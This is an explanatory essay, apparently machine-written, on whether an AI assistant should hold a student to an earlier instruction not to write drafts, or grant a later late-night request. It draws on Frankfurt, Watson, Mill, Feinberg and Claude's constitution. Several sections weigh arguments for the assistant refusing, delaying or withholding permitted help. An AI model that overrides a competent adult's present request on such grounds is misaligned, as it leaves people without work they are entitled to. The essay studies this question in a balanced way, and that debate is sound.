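# Respecting Users' Wishes to Rely on AI Less

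## What it means to want to rely on AI less

Some people want to rely less on AI assistants such as ChatGPT or Claude, or to do more of their own work, but keep asking for the help they meant to give up. An assistant with a record of the earlier wish then has conflicting instructions from the same person. Philosophers have long discussed similar conflicts, such as those of smokers who wish they did not want to smoke, but an assistant, unlike a cigarette, can take instructions from the person using it.

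A student who wants to become a better writer might tell an assistant on Sunday, "Make me write my own first drafts, even if I ask you not to," and then ask it for a draft at 11 p.m. on Thursday, with an essay due. People describe similar conflicts in themselves. The University Times, an Irish student newspaper, published a 2026 opinion piece titled *I Know I Shouldn't Use It But I Still Do*. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026) collected written accounts from 290 chatbot users aged 18 to 25 in the United States. One admitted turning to chatbots "too quickly" while knowing that doing the work unaided would probably be better.

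### Three wishes behind one instruction

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which a person ranks one thing above another. A first-order preference is about what to do or have, as when the student would rather receive a draft on Thursday than write one. A second-order preference is about one's own preferences. The encyclopedia's example is an addict who prefers not to prefer smoking. The student has one if they would rather not feel drawn to the assistant whenever they face a blank page. In a 1971 essay quoted on a Pomona College course page, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called such wants "second-order desires" and thought only humans had them.

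Sunday's instruction could express any of three wishes. The student may want to write better, which is a long-term goal, to draft alone, which is a plan, or to stop feeling tempted to use the assistant. Only the third is a second-order preference in the strict sense, because it concerns what the student wants rather than what the student does or achieves.

We can tell these wishes apart by what would satisfy them. The goal of writing better is satisfied however the improvement comes about, and some students might improve by analyzing drafts that the assistant wrote. The plan to write without the assistant succeeds if the student writes the drafts, even while longing for the assistant. But if the student gets through the term on willpower alone and the longing has not weakened, the second-order preference to want the assistant less remains unsatisfied.

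The difference affects how much Thursday's request matters. If the student has only a goal, one essay out of many may hardly matter. If the student has a plan, the request breaks it. And if the student wants to feel less drawn to using AI, a refusal might not help much, since it can prevent the draft without making the student want it any less.

Work on AI often groups these wishes together. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026), for example, describes a benchmark (a standard set of test cases) in which a person's long-term goal conflicts with an immediate preference, as when workout intensity competes with injury prevention. Both sides of that conflict are first-order, since someone can want hard workouts and healthy knees without having any opinion about their own desires. The designers also decided in advance which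 side counts by labeling the goal as the person's genuine objective and giving the AI system a matching goal, whereas the student's assistant has no such label to work from.

A preference does not take priority just because it is second-order. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) argues that any ethics of how AI systems change people's wants has to take second-order preferences into account, but adds that a weak one should not automatically override a strong first-order one. The student may have written Sunday's message in a brief mood of self-improvement, and Thursday's essay may decide whether they pass the course.

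Franklin and colleagues also distinguish stated preferences, which people report when asked, from revealed preferences, which observers infer from choices. Sunday's message states a preference. Thursday's request is both a statement and a choice, so a system that learned only from users' choices would take it into account but ignore Sunday's message. According to the paper, designers of recommender systems (software that selects songs or videos for users) largely stopped using people's ratings because the ratings predicted behavior less well.

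Reflective endorsement is a more demanding standard than either kind of preference. It means the approval that a person gives, or would give, to a desire or habit after thinking it over. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's published account of how its assistant Claude should behave, uses this standard when it describes acceptable reliance as the kind a person "would endorse on reflection." Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, and that reliance is fine. The constitution treats the situation differently once the person has expressed a desire to improve their own abilities, as the student has.

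*Constructive Alignment* (2026) defines reflective endorsement by whether a person still supports a course of events when judging it later, with whatever preferences they have by then. Whether they endorse it therefore depends on when they judge it. The student may be grateful for the draft on Friday morning, with the essay handed in, but regret it some months later in an exam hall with no assistant.

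### Less of what?

People who want to rely on AI less may mean something other than asking for fewer drafts, so it helps to separate reliance from engagement. Reliance is depending on an assistant for tasks, decisions, skills or emotional support. Engagement is how much and how often a person uses a product, which companies can measure by time, messages or return visits. OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people accomplish what they came for, though it also pays attention to whether they return daily, weekly or monthly.

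Reliance and engagement can move in opposite directions. Suppose a student who used to spend an hour arguing over an outline with the assistant now pastes in the essay question and copies out the answer. The student spends only a minute with the assistant but relies on it more. Heavy use can also be harmless. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI systems, sets out criteria for spotting dependency. Under these criteria, even an exchange of 30 to 100 or more messages on a complex task does not count as dependency without further evidence.

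Wanting to rely on AI less can mean wanting at least four things: to spend less time with it, hand it fewer tasks, defer to it on fewer decisions, or seek less emotional support from it. A remedy designed for one can easily fail to address the others.

Android Authority's *Before I knew it, ChatGPT went from a useful tool* (2025) describes a man who was losing too much time to AI. He didn't rely on it for anything he considered truly important, but he enjoyed long conversations about history and philosophy, and kept noticing that it was past midnight and that he had meant to play a board game with his children. He began to set a timer and switch to something else when it rang, and he reports that he came to want the conversations less. This is one person's account, and he was cutting back on videos and other distractions at the same time. Still, a timer suited his problem better than a rule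 against having AI write his drafts, which wouldn't have helped him. It wouldn't suit the student, whose request takes only a minute.

People who complain of using AI too much may mean frequent use rather than long sessions. In the survey by Milton and colleagues, respondents who felt dependent typically used chatbots several times a day, while the rest typically used them several times a week. The length of a single session did not distinguish the two groups. These self-reports from one questionnaire cannot show that frequent use causes the feeling of dependence, but they suggest that a cap on session length could miss someone who makes twenty short visits a day. Milton and colleagues make a similar point about laws in some US states that require a warning after three hours with a "companion chatbot."

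People who want to rely on AI less for tasks are usually worried about losing skill. One programmer in the survey had gone from writing code to reviewing code a chatbot wrote, and felt their own ability slipping. A time limit is a poor remedy for this, because reviewing can take as long as writing did. It could even backfire, because the quickest way to stay under a daily cap is to ask for the whole program or essay in one message.

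Deferring decisions to AI is another kind of reliance. The student might follow Sunday's rule exactly and write every sentence alone, but still ask the assistant which question to answer, what to argue and whether to drop the course. Another of the survey's respondents felt a need to talk to a chatbot before making any decision. Research on AI-assisted decisions offers limited help here because, as *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains, it usually treats reliance as excessive when a person accepts wrong advice. Showing how confident the system is may help people catch bad advice, but it does little for someone who receives good advice and would like to get used to deciding without it.

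Emotional support fits the pattern least well. Nguyen and colleagues define emotional reliance as how far people look to an AI for comfort and for help managing their feelings, and they do not regard it as a problem in itself. They reserve "overreliance" for use that becomes increasingly intense, compulsive or exclusive, or that reduces a person's autonomy. One young adult told Milton and colleagues that they feel they have to talk to a chatbot to feel better when they are anxious. Telling someone in that position to try it themselves first, which is reasonable advice about an essay, could be cruel during a panic at two in the morning. They may want more help from other people, which limiting the assistant would not provide. Askell and colleagues therefore want Claude to give emotional support while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of it.

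The student's instruction is about fairly narrow tasks. It mentions first drafts but leaves open whether the assistant may suggest a structure, comment on a paragraph or calm the student down.

### What the assistant can do on Thursday

Because the instruction leaves so much open, the assistant has more choices than following what the user said on Sunday or what they said on Thursday. The table lists six, from the most permissive to the most restrictive.

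| Response | What happens at 11 p.m. | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | The assistant writes the draft. | Sunday's instruction has no effect. |
| Remind and comply | The assistant mentions the instruction, then writes the draft. | The student learns to skip the reminder. |
| Ask | The assistant asks whether the instruction still stands and acts on the answer. | A student in a hurry gives whichever answer produces the draft. |
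| Offer partial help | The assistant poses questions, sketches an outline or comments on the student's own paragraphs. | The outline grows into a draft. |
| Delay | The assistant writes the draft after a wait, or once the student has attempted a paragraph. | Close to a deadline, a wait amounts to a refusal. |
| Decline | The assistant refuses to write the draft and explains why. | The student misses the deadline or opens another assistant. |

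Read literally, Sunday's message rules out complying, with or without a reminder. The student wrote "even if I ask you not to," which covers exactly this request. That wording also makes it awkward to ask whether the student still wants the rule, since the student has already told the assistant to disregard a no. But circumstances may have changed in ways the student did not foresee, and Askell and colleagues advise asking for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous. They also warn against paternalism, which means interfering with a person's choice for that person's own good. People disagree about whether holding the student to their own rule counts as paternalism.

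Partial help is probably a good compromise for a student with two days to spare, but at 11 p.m. it may satisfy neither the wish to practice nor the wish to finish on time. An outline detailed enough to get the essay in on time would take away much of the practice the student wanted, while a few probing questions may give the student good practice but leave the essay late.

### Four views and what divides them

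The best response depends on which of the student's wishes the assistant should follow, and there are four main views. The first is that it should follow the wish the student formed on reflection, because what people approve of after thinking it over represents them better than what they ask for when tired and under pressure. The second, which most directly opposes the first, is that it should follow the present request, because the student on Thursday is an adult who knows about the deadline and may revise Sunday's rule like any other decision. The third is that it should enforce limits set in advance, because people can foresee that they will give extra weight to immediate costs and benefits (present bias) and are entitled to ask for protection from this. The fourth is that it should slow use down without forbidding it, through a pause or an extra step that gives the student time to think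 before deciding.

The arguments for respecting the reflective wish and for enforcing limits both favor holding back on Thursday, so they are easy to confuse. Changing what happened on Sunday shows the difference. If the student had never given an instruction and had only remarked, several times over the term, that they would like to write better, the reflective wish would still give the assistant some reason to hold back, but there would be no limit to enforce. There would be a limit, but little reflection behind it, if the student had set the rule on a whim.

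Much of the remaining disagreement is about facts. One question is whether the wish to cut back is a sign of real harm, or whether people also feel guilty about habits that do them good. If the drafts do the student little harm, the assistant has less reason to withhold them, whatever the student said on Sunday. The case for enforcement also depends on whether self-set limits work, and whether a student who meets a refusal will start writing or look for a way around it. An assistant would also need to tell a lapse, in which the student acts against a wish they still hold, from a change of mind, and it may have only a few typed lines to go on. Someone could accept the argument for enforcing Sunday's rule and still want the assistant to comply with the student's new request because they doubt it can tell the difference. It is also unclear whether companies will build assistants that help customers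 use them less.

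## The view that the reflective wish should govern

When the student asks for a draft on Thursday, the desire for it is plainly the student's own, and people who think the assistant should hold back can accept this. They claim that Sunday's wish belongs to the student more fully, because the student reflected on the temptation and decided against it, and that anyone acting for the student should give that wish more weight. Much of the philosophical support for this idea comes from Harry Frankfurt's essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), which Gary Watson reprinted alongside his own criticism of it in *Free Will* (1982).

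### Frankfurt on desire and the will

People have many first-order desires at once, and Frankfurt reserves the word "will" for the one that moves a person all the way to action. A person's will in this sense can differ from their intention, because a stronger desire can override even a settled intention. If the student sends the request on Thursday, the desire for a draft is the student's will at that moment, even if they firmly intended to write alone.

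Frankfurt points out that wanting to have a desire does not always mean wanting to act on it. A doctor who treats drug addicts might want to feel a craving for the drug in order to understand the patients better, without wanting to take it. The doctor has only a second-order desire. Someone who wants their desire to concentrate on their work to be the one that moves them to act has what Frankfurt calls a second-order volition. He considers second-order volitions essential to being a person.

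Sunday's instruction reads like a second-order volition. By adding "even if I ask you not to," the student predicts wanting a draft and asks that this desire not determine what happens. That wish can be fulfilled while the temptation lasts, unlike a wish to stop feeling tempted.

Frankfurt illustrates the idea with three drug addicts whose cravings are equally irresistible. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and always fights it, but loses every time. By siding with the desire to abstain, he makes that desire "more truly his own," in Frankfurt's phrase, and can sensibly claim that he takes the drug against his will. The wanton addict does not care which desire wins. Frankfurt calls any creature without second-order volitions a wanton, including animals and very young children. A wanton may still reason cleverly about how to get what it wants. The willing addict is delighted to be addicted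 and would try to revive the craving if it faded. His will is not free, because the craving would prevail whether or not he approved of it, but Frankfurt still thinks he takes the drug freely.

Students of all three sorts could send the same request for a draft at 11 p.m. One hates sending it. Another has never wondered whether to want AI drafts. A third has decided that editing matters more than drafting and is happy to have AI write the drafts. Frankfurt's account suggests a reason to hold back only with the first student. Even there the comparison is loose, because Frankfurt assumes a craving that nobody could resist, and most people who ask for a draft could choose not to.

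Frankfurt set out to explain what makes a will free, and someone could agree with his whole account and still think that other people should do as they are asked. Using the account to advise an assistant requires an extra premise, that those who act for someone should favor the desires that person sides with. It also requires a reason to call those desires reflective, because Frankfurt says in a footnote that people may form second-order volitions capriciously, without serious thought about what is at stake. Sunday's message could be a second-order volition even if the student typed it in ten seconds after reading an alarming headline.

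A refusal would also not by itself give the student the will they wanted. Frankfurt distinguishes freedom of action, being able to do what one wants, from freedom of the will, being able to have the will one wants. An assistant that declines limits what the student can do, but the desire for a draft has already moved the student to ask. The student gets the will they wanted only if the desire to write then moves them to start a paragraph instead of opening another assistant. A good opening question from the assistant might do more to bring this about than a refusal would.

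### Autonomy, and preferences among preferences

Gerald Dworkin developed a similar account of free action and linked it to autonomy. *Acting Freely* (1970) proposed that people act freely when they act for reasons they do not mind acting on. The student on Thursday may mind very much that tiredness is the reason. In *Autonomy and Behavior Control* (1976), Dworkin added the condition of procedural independence, which requires that people form their views about their own desires without manipulation, deception or similar interference. Suppose a tutor had falsely told the class that anyone who uses AI for a draft forgets how to write within a month. The assistant would then have less reason to follow Sunday's instruction, because it resulted from deception. The same condition would count against the student's approval of AI drafts if the assistant had cultivated that approval.

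Dworkin later dropped the requirement that a person's desires match their reflective attitude toward them. In *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), he defined autonomy as the capacity to reflect critically on one's first-order desires and to accept them or try to change them in light of higher-order preferences and values. He also treated autonomy as a feature of how someone lives over long stretches, so one draft on one Thursday hardly affects the student's autonomy in this sense. But if every instruction of this kind stopped having any effect within days, the student would have little power to change their own habits, and the assistant would be part of the reason.

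Richard Jeffrey, a decision theorist, put the same sort of conflict into formal terms in *Preference among Preferences* (1974). His example is a smoker who prefers smoking to abstaining but would prefer to have the opposite preference. For the student, let D stand for having the assistant write the draft, let W stand for writing it alone, and read ≻ as "is preferred to." On Thursday the student's preferences are:

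D ≻ W

(W ≻ D) ≻ (D ≻ W)

The top line compares two ways of producing an essay and the bottom line compares two states of mind, so they don't contradict each other. Jeffrey could put both into one ranking because, in his version of decision theory, people rank propositions, and a proposition can be about the person's own preferences. The notation records that the student is at odds with themselves, but it doesn't give the bottom line priority over the top one or settle what anyone should do about the conflict.

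The formal version also exposes a difficulty, which arises if a preference does nothing but lead to the matching choice. Preferring D then gets the student the draft, and preferring W gets them an evening of writing alone. Since the student ranks the draft higher, they ought to be glad to have the preference that produces it, contrary to the bottom line. The difficulty goes away if a preference for writing alone would also bring other benefits, such as steadier practice all term or an easier time in the exam. That reply is plausible, but it makes the conflict look more like one between tonight's essay and a term's worth of learning, both of which the student cares about in the ordinary first-order way, than one between higher and lower desires.

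### Why should the higher desire win?

Watson takes this doubt much further in *Free Agency* (1975). He argues that a second-order volition is itself a desire, so adding one to a conflict only adds another competing desire. People might be wantons about their second-order volitions, meaning that they have them without caring which prevails.

If being higher-order were enough to give a desire authority, there would also be no obvious place to stop. The student wants their desire to write alone to be the one they act on. They may also wish they were less severe with themselves about work, and so wish they did not have that second-order volition. Then they may suspect that this wish for leniency is an excuse, and want to lose it too. Each new attitude is one order higher than the last and supports the opposite choice. An assistant that followed the highest one would be following whichever attitude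 the student happened to reach last.

Frankfurt anticipated the regress in 1971. He accepted that the series has no theoretical limit, but held that people can end it without being arbitrary by identifying decisively with one of their first-order desires. The commitment then "resounds" through all the higher orders, leaving no further question about them to ask. Watson objects that the stopping point is still arbitrary if being decisive only means declining to go any higher. And if the decisive commitment is what matters, the orders of desire aren't needed to explain it, because people can commit themselves directly to a course of action. On Sunday the student was probably thinking about essays and exams, and only afterward formed a view about which desire should win.

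In Watson's view, some desires have authority because they express what the person values. He contrasts these with the desire of a squash player who is losing badly and wants to smash the opponent in the face with the racquet. The player does not see even a small benefit in doing this. A person's values, for Watson, are the principles and ends they would put forward, in a cool moment and without self-deception, as making for a good and defensible life. People act unfreely when their desires move them to do something other than what they judge best. He adds that a desire can color someone's judgment for as long as it lasts. At 11 p.m. the student may sincerely believe that nobody learns anything from first drafts, even though they believed the opposite on Sunday and will believe it again by Saturday.

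Watson's account gives the reflective view a better foundation than Frankfurt's hierarchy does, since it explains why the student's calmer opinion should matter. But it does not guarantee that Sunday's wish should govern, because the judgments Watson means are about what to do in particular circumstances, all things considered. The student values passing the course as well as writing well. With the deadline close and a failing grade likely, they could calmly decide to use an AI draft tonight, and Thursday's request would then express their values too. Watson also admits that neither his account nor Frankfurt's deals with people whose reflective attitudes come from indoctrination, a weakness in both.

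### Wholeheartedness and policies

Frankfurt returned to the regress in *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987), where he compared it to checking a sum. Someone can always check again, but a person who has checked and sees no reason for doubt can stop without being arbitrary. Similarly, people who are wholehearted about a desire have no unresolved conflict about where they stand on it. In *The Faintest Passion* (1992), he explained this as a kind of satisfaction, meaning that the person has no tendency to want their attitude changed. The regress ends because this satisfaction is not a further attitude that needs its own approval.

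Michael Bratman, a philosopher of action, objected that people can be satisfied in Frankfurt's sense, with no inclination to reconsider, because they are depressed or worn out. A student might be satisfied in this way because they have given up on ever writing well, and it would be odd to treat that as their deepest view. The reflective wish may also not be the wholehearted one, since the student might have been in two minds on Sunday and have no doubts on Thursday. Frankfurt could answer that people can be wholehearted about resisting something that still tempts them, so expecting to be tempted does not show that the student was in two minds. That is fair, but an assistant would need more than the wording of one message to tell whether they were.

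Bratman's own solution relies on plans. In *Reflection, Planning, and Temporally Extended Agency* (2000), he describes self-governing policies, which are general commitments about which desires to treat as reasons when deciding what to do. The student might have a policy of not counting tiredness as a reason to hand over a draft. Bratman thinks such policies have authority because they organize a person's life over time. Unlike a passing urge, they connect what the student decided on Sunday with what they do on Thursday and in the following month.

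Of the replies to Watson, this one seems to fit the draft example best. It explains why a general rule the student has kept for weeks should count for more than one evening's request, and why a rule typed on a whim should not, since that rule has not yet organized anything. But policies in Bratman's sense allow exceptions, so the student may coherently think, "I'm keeping the rule, but not tonight." A policy can also organize someone's life while making it worse, as a strict rule never to ask anyone for help probably would.

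### When the reflective wish is the worse one

Nomy Arpaly's objection in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003) draws on cases like that of Emily, who has long believed that she ought to do a doctorate in chemistry. Once in the program, Emily becomes restless, sad and unmotivated. She is badly suited to it, and her feelings are a response to good evidence of this, but she takes them for weakness. If she leaves, she acts against her best judgment, but she may be acting more rationally than if she had stayed. Arpaly also discusses Huckleberry Finn, who believes he ought to turn in Jim, a man escaping slavery, but cannot do it. Huck's considered opinion is the product of a slave-owning society, while he is reluctant because he sees Jim as a person.

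These examples show that the reflective judgment is not always the better guide, but not that temptation is usually wise. The student's tiredness at 11 p.m. is weak evidence about whether drafting is worth learning. Two months of asking for a draft every Thursday might be stronger evidence, if the reason turns out to be that they are on the wrong course or have an undiagnosed difficulty with writing.

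Suppose a dyslexic user relies on an assistant to correct their spelling and organize their emails. A colleague laughs about it, and that evening the user tells the assistant to stop helping with their writing, even if they ask. Their only reason is shame; they don't especially want to learn to spell, and their emails are better with help. The next day, the user has to send a long email and asks for help.

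On Frankfurt's 1971 account, this person is in the same position as the student. Each wants help, has a second-order volition that this desire should not lead to action, and lapses. If the user has applied the rule for some months, Bratman's account may support the rule too. Arpaly would ask which attitude responds to good reasons, and here the request does, because the user needs to send a clear email and the help works. A colleague's laughter is no evidence against asking for it.

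Watson can also treat the two cases differently, because he separates what people value from attitudes they have merely absorbed. He observes that someone raised to think divorce is wicked may feel an aversion to it while seeing no justification for staying married. Similarly, the dyslexic user may feel ashamed of using the assistant without judging that it is wrong to use it. Watson also notes that when an unsatisfied desire causes suffering, the suffering is a reason to get rid of the desire, either by satisfying it or in another way, such as by taking a cold shower. The shame likewise gives the user a reason to stop feeling ashamed, which they could do by giving up the help or by coming to see that they need not apologize for it.

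An assistant should still hesitate to dismiss a wish as mere shame. Charles Taylor, in an essay that Watson also reprinted, imagines someone who overeats and sees this as degrading. A skeptic might call that feeling a leftover childhood fear of punishment and tell the person to think only about cholesterol and heart disease. The person might reply that the skeptic is avoiding a harder judgment about how to live. Taylor does not settle the dispute. Similarly, a user who calls AI help "cheating" may be repeating a colleague's taunt or stating a standard they sincerely hold. The dyslexic case is easy only because its description includes the user's motive. A real assistant would see only an instruction to stop, and would be wise to ask about the reason that same evening, when no email is waiting.

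### What Anthropic asks of Claude

Anthropic has adopted a version of the reflective view for its assistant, Claude. *Claude's new constitution* (2026), the company's January announcement, describes the constitution as the final authority on how Claude should behave, but warns that Claude may not always live up to it. Anthropic also calls the constitution a living document and promises to keep an up-to-date version on its website. In late November 2026, the preface by Askell and colleagues on that site matched the January one almost word for word and mentioned no revision.

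Askell and colleagues judge reliance by what a person "would endorse on reflection," meaning what the person would approve of after thinking it over, whether or not they have actually done so. Someone who asks for a piece of code has usually approved of nothing beyond getting the code, so Claude would have no actual endorsement of the reliance to consult. The hypothetical standard lets Claude write the code on the reasonable guess that the person would be happy to rely on Claude for it.

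For many requests the two tests agree, but they can come apart in either direction.

| Case | Has the person endorsed the reliance? | Would they endorse it on reflection? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone asks for code and has never thought about learning to write it. | They have taken no view. | Probably |
| The student asks for a draft on Thursday. | No, they rejected it on Sunday. | It depends on what they reflect on. |
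| The dyslexic user asks for help with an email. | No, they rejected it out of shame. | Yes |
| A student is content to have AI write everything, unaware that the final exam bars it. | Yes | Probably not |

The hypothetical test is attractive in the dyslexic user's case because actual endorsement would hold this person to a rule they would drop if they thought it through. The test is also attractive in the reverse case of the student who does not know about the exam, whose approval rests on a mistake. The assistant does not need to keep estimating what this student would want, since it can mention the exam and see what the student decides.

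The case of the student in the main example is harder, because reflection has no single result. The student may approve of using one AI draft in an emergency tonight but disapprove of a habit of doing so in one emergency after another all term. Their answer may also depend on when someone asks, as with the student who is grateful on Friday but regretful in the exam hall. Philosophers who favor hypothetical tests usually specify that the person reflects calmly and knows the relevant facts. An assistant that applied both conditions would still have to decide whether to ask about one essay or about thirty.

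Askell and colleagues do not rely on the hypothetical test alone. Their exception for people who say they want to build their own skills depends on what someone has actually told Claude. The exception covers the student, but it does not clearly cover the dyslexic user, who asked for less help and never asked to get better at spelling. Wanting to rely on AI less and wanting to improve often go together, but the exception gives special weight only to the wish to improve. They also mention cases in which Claude "can reasonably infer" that dependence is not in the person's interest, but a reasonable inference about the dyslexic user would probably favor helping.

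The exception leaves open what Claude should do when it applies. The text lists several things Claude should attend to, and on Thursday they conflict. The student's immediate desire is for a draft. Their final goals, the deeper aims behind the request, include both passing the course and learning to write. Claude should attend to the student's long-term flourishing, which may favor holding back. It should also respect the student's right to make decisions within their own life, but the student has now made two opposite decisions. Askell and colleagues illustrate autonomy with a user who wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with. Claude can voice its concerns but should then do as the user asks. Applied to the draft, that would mean reminding the student of Sunday's instruction and then writing it. The cases are not quite parallel, however, because the student's request conflicts with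 their own earlier instruction, while the bug case involves a disagreement between Claude and the user.

Askell and colleagues want Claude to be more cautious about instructions that unlock unusual behavior than about instructions to be more conservative. At most, this supports readily accepting a restriction like Sunday's when the user first sets it. It gives little help in deciding how hard the restriction should be to remove, as the user asks on Thursday. The extra caution is there because unlocking can produce dangerous content, but lifting this restriction would only let Claude draft an essay, which it does by default.

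The text therefore supports treating Sunday's instruction as evidence that the reliance may not be acceptable, without requiring a refusal. That seems right, because an expressed wish is better evidence of what someone would endorse than the assistant's general impression of what is good for students. But the less a user has said, the more an assistant applying the hypothetical test has to guess, and the more easily it can mistake its designers' ideas about a good life for the user's own reflection. Askell and colleagues tell Claude not to impose its own notion of what is good for people, but a test that asks what someone would think could lead it to do so. This is one reason others prefer to go by what the user is asking for now.

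## The view that the present request should govern

By 11 p.m. on Thursday, the student knows how tired they are, how much of the reading they have done and the consequences of a late essay. The assistant has only two messages, one from Sunday and one from that night. People who think it should write the draft can accept that the student may regret it, but they doubt that the assistant can tell which message better represents the student, or that it would have the right to act on its judgment if it could.

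### Mill on who knows best

John Stuart Mill made the classic case for leaving such decisions to the person concerned. In *On Liberty* (1859), he argued that society may use force against an adult only to prevent harm to others, and that the person's own good is not a sufficient reason. One of his reasons was that even the most ordinary people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can, so outsiders who interfere in purely personal conduct will probably do so wrongly and in the wrong place. Psychologists have found that people often misjudge what they will want, but Mill's argument doesn't require them to be infallible, since a stranger with less information may do worse.

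Mill accepted reasoning and pleading with people. He also thought a passerby could seize someone about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there was no time to shout, because that person doesn't want to fall into the river. If a fall is possible but not certain, the passerby should give a warning and then let an adult in a normal state of mind cross. The student already knows the risk, because they described it to the assistant on Sunday. On Mill's approach, the assistant could remind the student of it and would then let the student decide.

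The same adult also made Sunday's decision, so we need a reason why Mill's argument doesn't protect that decision equally well. Mill discussed a similar problem in *Principles of Political Economy* (1848), where he listed exceptions to the rule that people are the best judges of their own interests. One exception is a person who tries to make an irrevocable decision now about what will be best for them in the distant future. He argued that we should trust people's judgment when it rests on present experience, but not when they form it before the experience and cannot reverse it afterward. He was thinking of permanent contracts, and four days is not a distant time, but his reasoning still favors the student who has the essay in front of them over the one who was imagining it on Sunday.

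However, Mill's principle does not directly forbid a refusal. He was writing about legal penalties and the pressure of public opinion, whereas an assistant that declines leaves the student free to write the essay or ask elsewhere. Similarly, a friend who won't buy cigarettes for a smoker isn't coercing anyone. Mill's point about knowledge applies better, since a refusal based on a poor guess can do harm without force.

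### Feinberg's two kinds of paternalism

Joel Feinberg, a philosopher of law, refined Mill's position in *Harm to Self* (1986). He rejected hard paternalism, which protects competent adults, against their will, from the consequences of their fully voluntary choices. He accepted soft paternalism, which interferes only when a choice is substantially nonvoluntary, or for long enough to find out whether it is. He thought soft paternalism barely deserved the name because it protects people from choices that are not really their own.

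Feinberg's soft paternalism doesn't require a choice to be perfectly voluntary, only voluntary enough for what is at stake, and the standard rises as the possible harm becomes graver and harder to reverse. He counted fatigue and severe time pressure among the things that make a choice less voluntary. Both affect the student, which gives some support to holding the student to Sunday's rule. But losing one evening's writing practice is a small harm that the student can make up for the following week, so the request doesn't have to meet a high standard. If being tired at 11 p.m. were enough to disqualify it, assistants would have to refuse much of what adults ask for at night.

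Feinberg's account does justify the assistant in asking whether the student remembers the rule and wants to set it aside tonight, and a clear yes should usually settle the matter. His test also applies to the earlier instruction, which doesn't pass just because it sounds responsible. The dyslexic user who gave up help with writing on the evening a colleague laughed at them was upset, and being upset also makes a choice less voluntary.

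### Economists on finding the true preference

More fundamentally, some economists doubt whether there is a true preference for the assistant to find. Behavioral economists have shown that people's choices are often inconsistent. Many of them treat the inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen by reasoning correctly. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that these economists imagine a perfectly rational agent inside a psychological shell and take that agent's wishes as the person's real ones. Nobody has explained the psychology of this inner agent, so its rationality is only an assumption.

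One of their examples is a field experiment by Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in which workers chose a free snack to be delivered a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungry, picked unhealthy snacks such as Mars bars more often than those who chose after lunch, even when the delivery time was the same. The time of day when someone chooses is a poor reason to want a different snack a week later, so the choices look irrational taken together, but this doesn't show whether the healthy or the unhealthy snack was the right choice.

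The student's judgments on Sunday and Thursday may differ in a similar way. A rested student can easily picture becoming a better writer and may forget how tedious a blank page is, while a tired student is likely to do the reverse. Both overlook something, even though we tend to assume that the rested student sees more clearly. As Arpaly's case of Emily suggested, the considered judgment is sometimes the one that ignores the evidence.

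Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are clearly mistakes. If energy suppliers sell an identical product and a customer picks a more expensive tariff because the pricing is confusing, that is a mistake because we can rank the tariffs by price. The student would make a similar mistake by asking for a draft without realizing that the course offers automatic extensions, and the assistant could correct it by mentioning them. But we have no measure like price for ranking writing practice against a night's sleep.

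Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman turned this kind of doubt into a direct argument against paternalist policy in *The Knowledge Problem of New Paternalism* (2009). They argued that planners would need to know people's true preferences, how large their biases are, how the biases interact, and what people already do to counteract them. For example, a student who knows they always give in a little may have set a stricter rule than they really wanted to compensate, so an assistant that enforced it to the letter would be stricter than the student intended.

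An example with invented numbers shows why it is hard to identify the true preference. Suppose the student values practicing writing at 10 and avoiding an evening's effort at 6. On Sunday, when both are in the future, writing alone is the better option. On Thursday the effort is immediate, and if the student now gives later benefits only half their weight, the practice is worth 5 and the draft is the better option. The two valuations conflict, but the arithmetic doesn't show that 10 is correct and 5 is an error. Paternalists usually favor the more patient valuation. Rizzo and Whitman object that the choices alone don't justify this, so paternalists need a further argument.

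The economists' objection is strongest against planners who have to guess what people want. The student has said what they want, or at least what they wanted last Sunday, so an assistant that takes this into account need not invent an inner agent. In a theoretical reply to the objection, *The Econ within or the Econ above* defends the idea behind corrected preferences by appealing to structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, and argues that this avoids inner agents altogether. It is less clear how much this would help the assistant, because the student's attitudes don't fit together and the student could fix that either by keeping the rule or by dropping it.

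Infante and colleagues examined how to define and measure welfare, and they set aside how paternalistic governments should be. Their critique therefore weakens one reason for withholding the draft but doesn't show that the assistant should write it. Sugden went further in *The Community of Advantage* (2018), which proposes giving people more opportunity to get whatever they turn out to want, whether or not their wants are consistent. By that standard, the assistant should write the draft when asked.

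### What the student did not know on Sunday

The student's valuation can also reverse without any bias. Suppose that on Wednesday a lecturer moves the deadline for a lab report up to match the essay's. The burden of spending an evening on the essay might then rise from 6 to 12, and a student who still valued the practice at 10 would ask for the draft. They would be applying the values they held on Sunday to facts they learned later.

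This is the argument from changed circumstances. On Sunday the student may not have known that an essay would be due on Thursday, or how the rest of the week would go, so it would be odd to treat Sunday's rule as their considered view of what to do about the deadline. The phrase "even if I ask you not to" doesn't fully resolve this. People who write such things usually expect temptation, and would probably be dismayed if an assistant held them to the rule on the night a parent went into the hospital.

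The argument is much weaker if the student is in the situation the rule was made for. Students know that essays have deadlines and that they will be tired the night before. If the lecturer set the essay in September and the student opened the document at ten tonight, little has changed except that the plan has become unpleasant. A rule that expired whenever an essay was due would also be nearly useless, since students seldom want drafts at any other time.

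Still, the student knows why they are asking this time, and the assistant may not. If it treats every request as a failure of willpower, it will sometimes refuse people who have good reasons to ask but no time to explain them.

### The assistant is not the student's guardian

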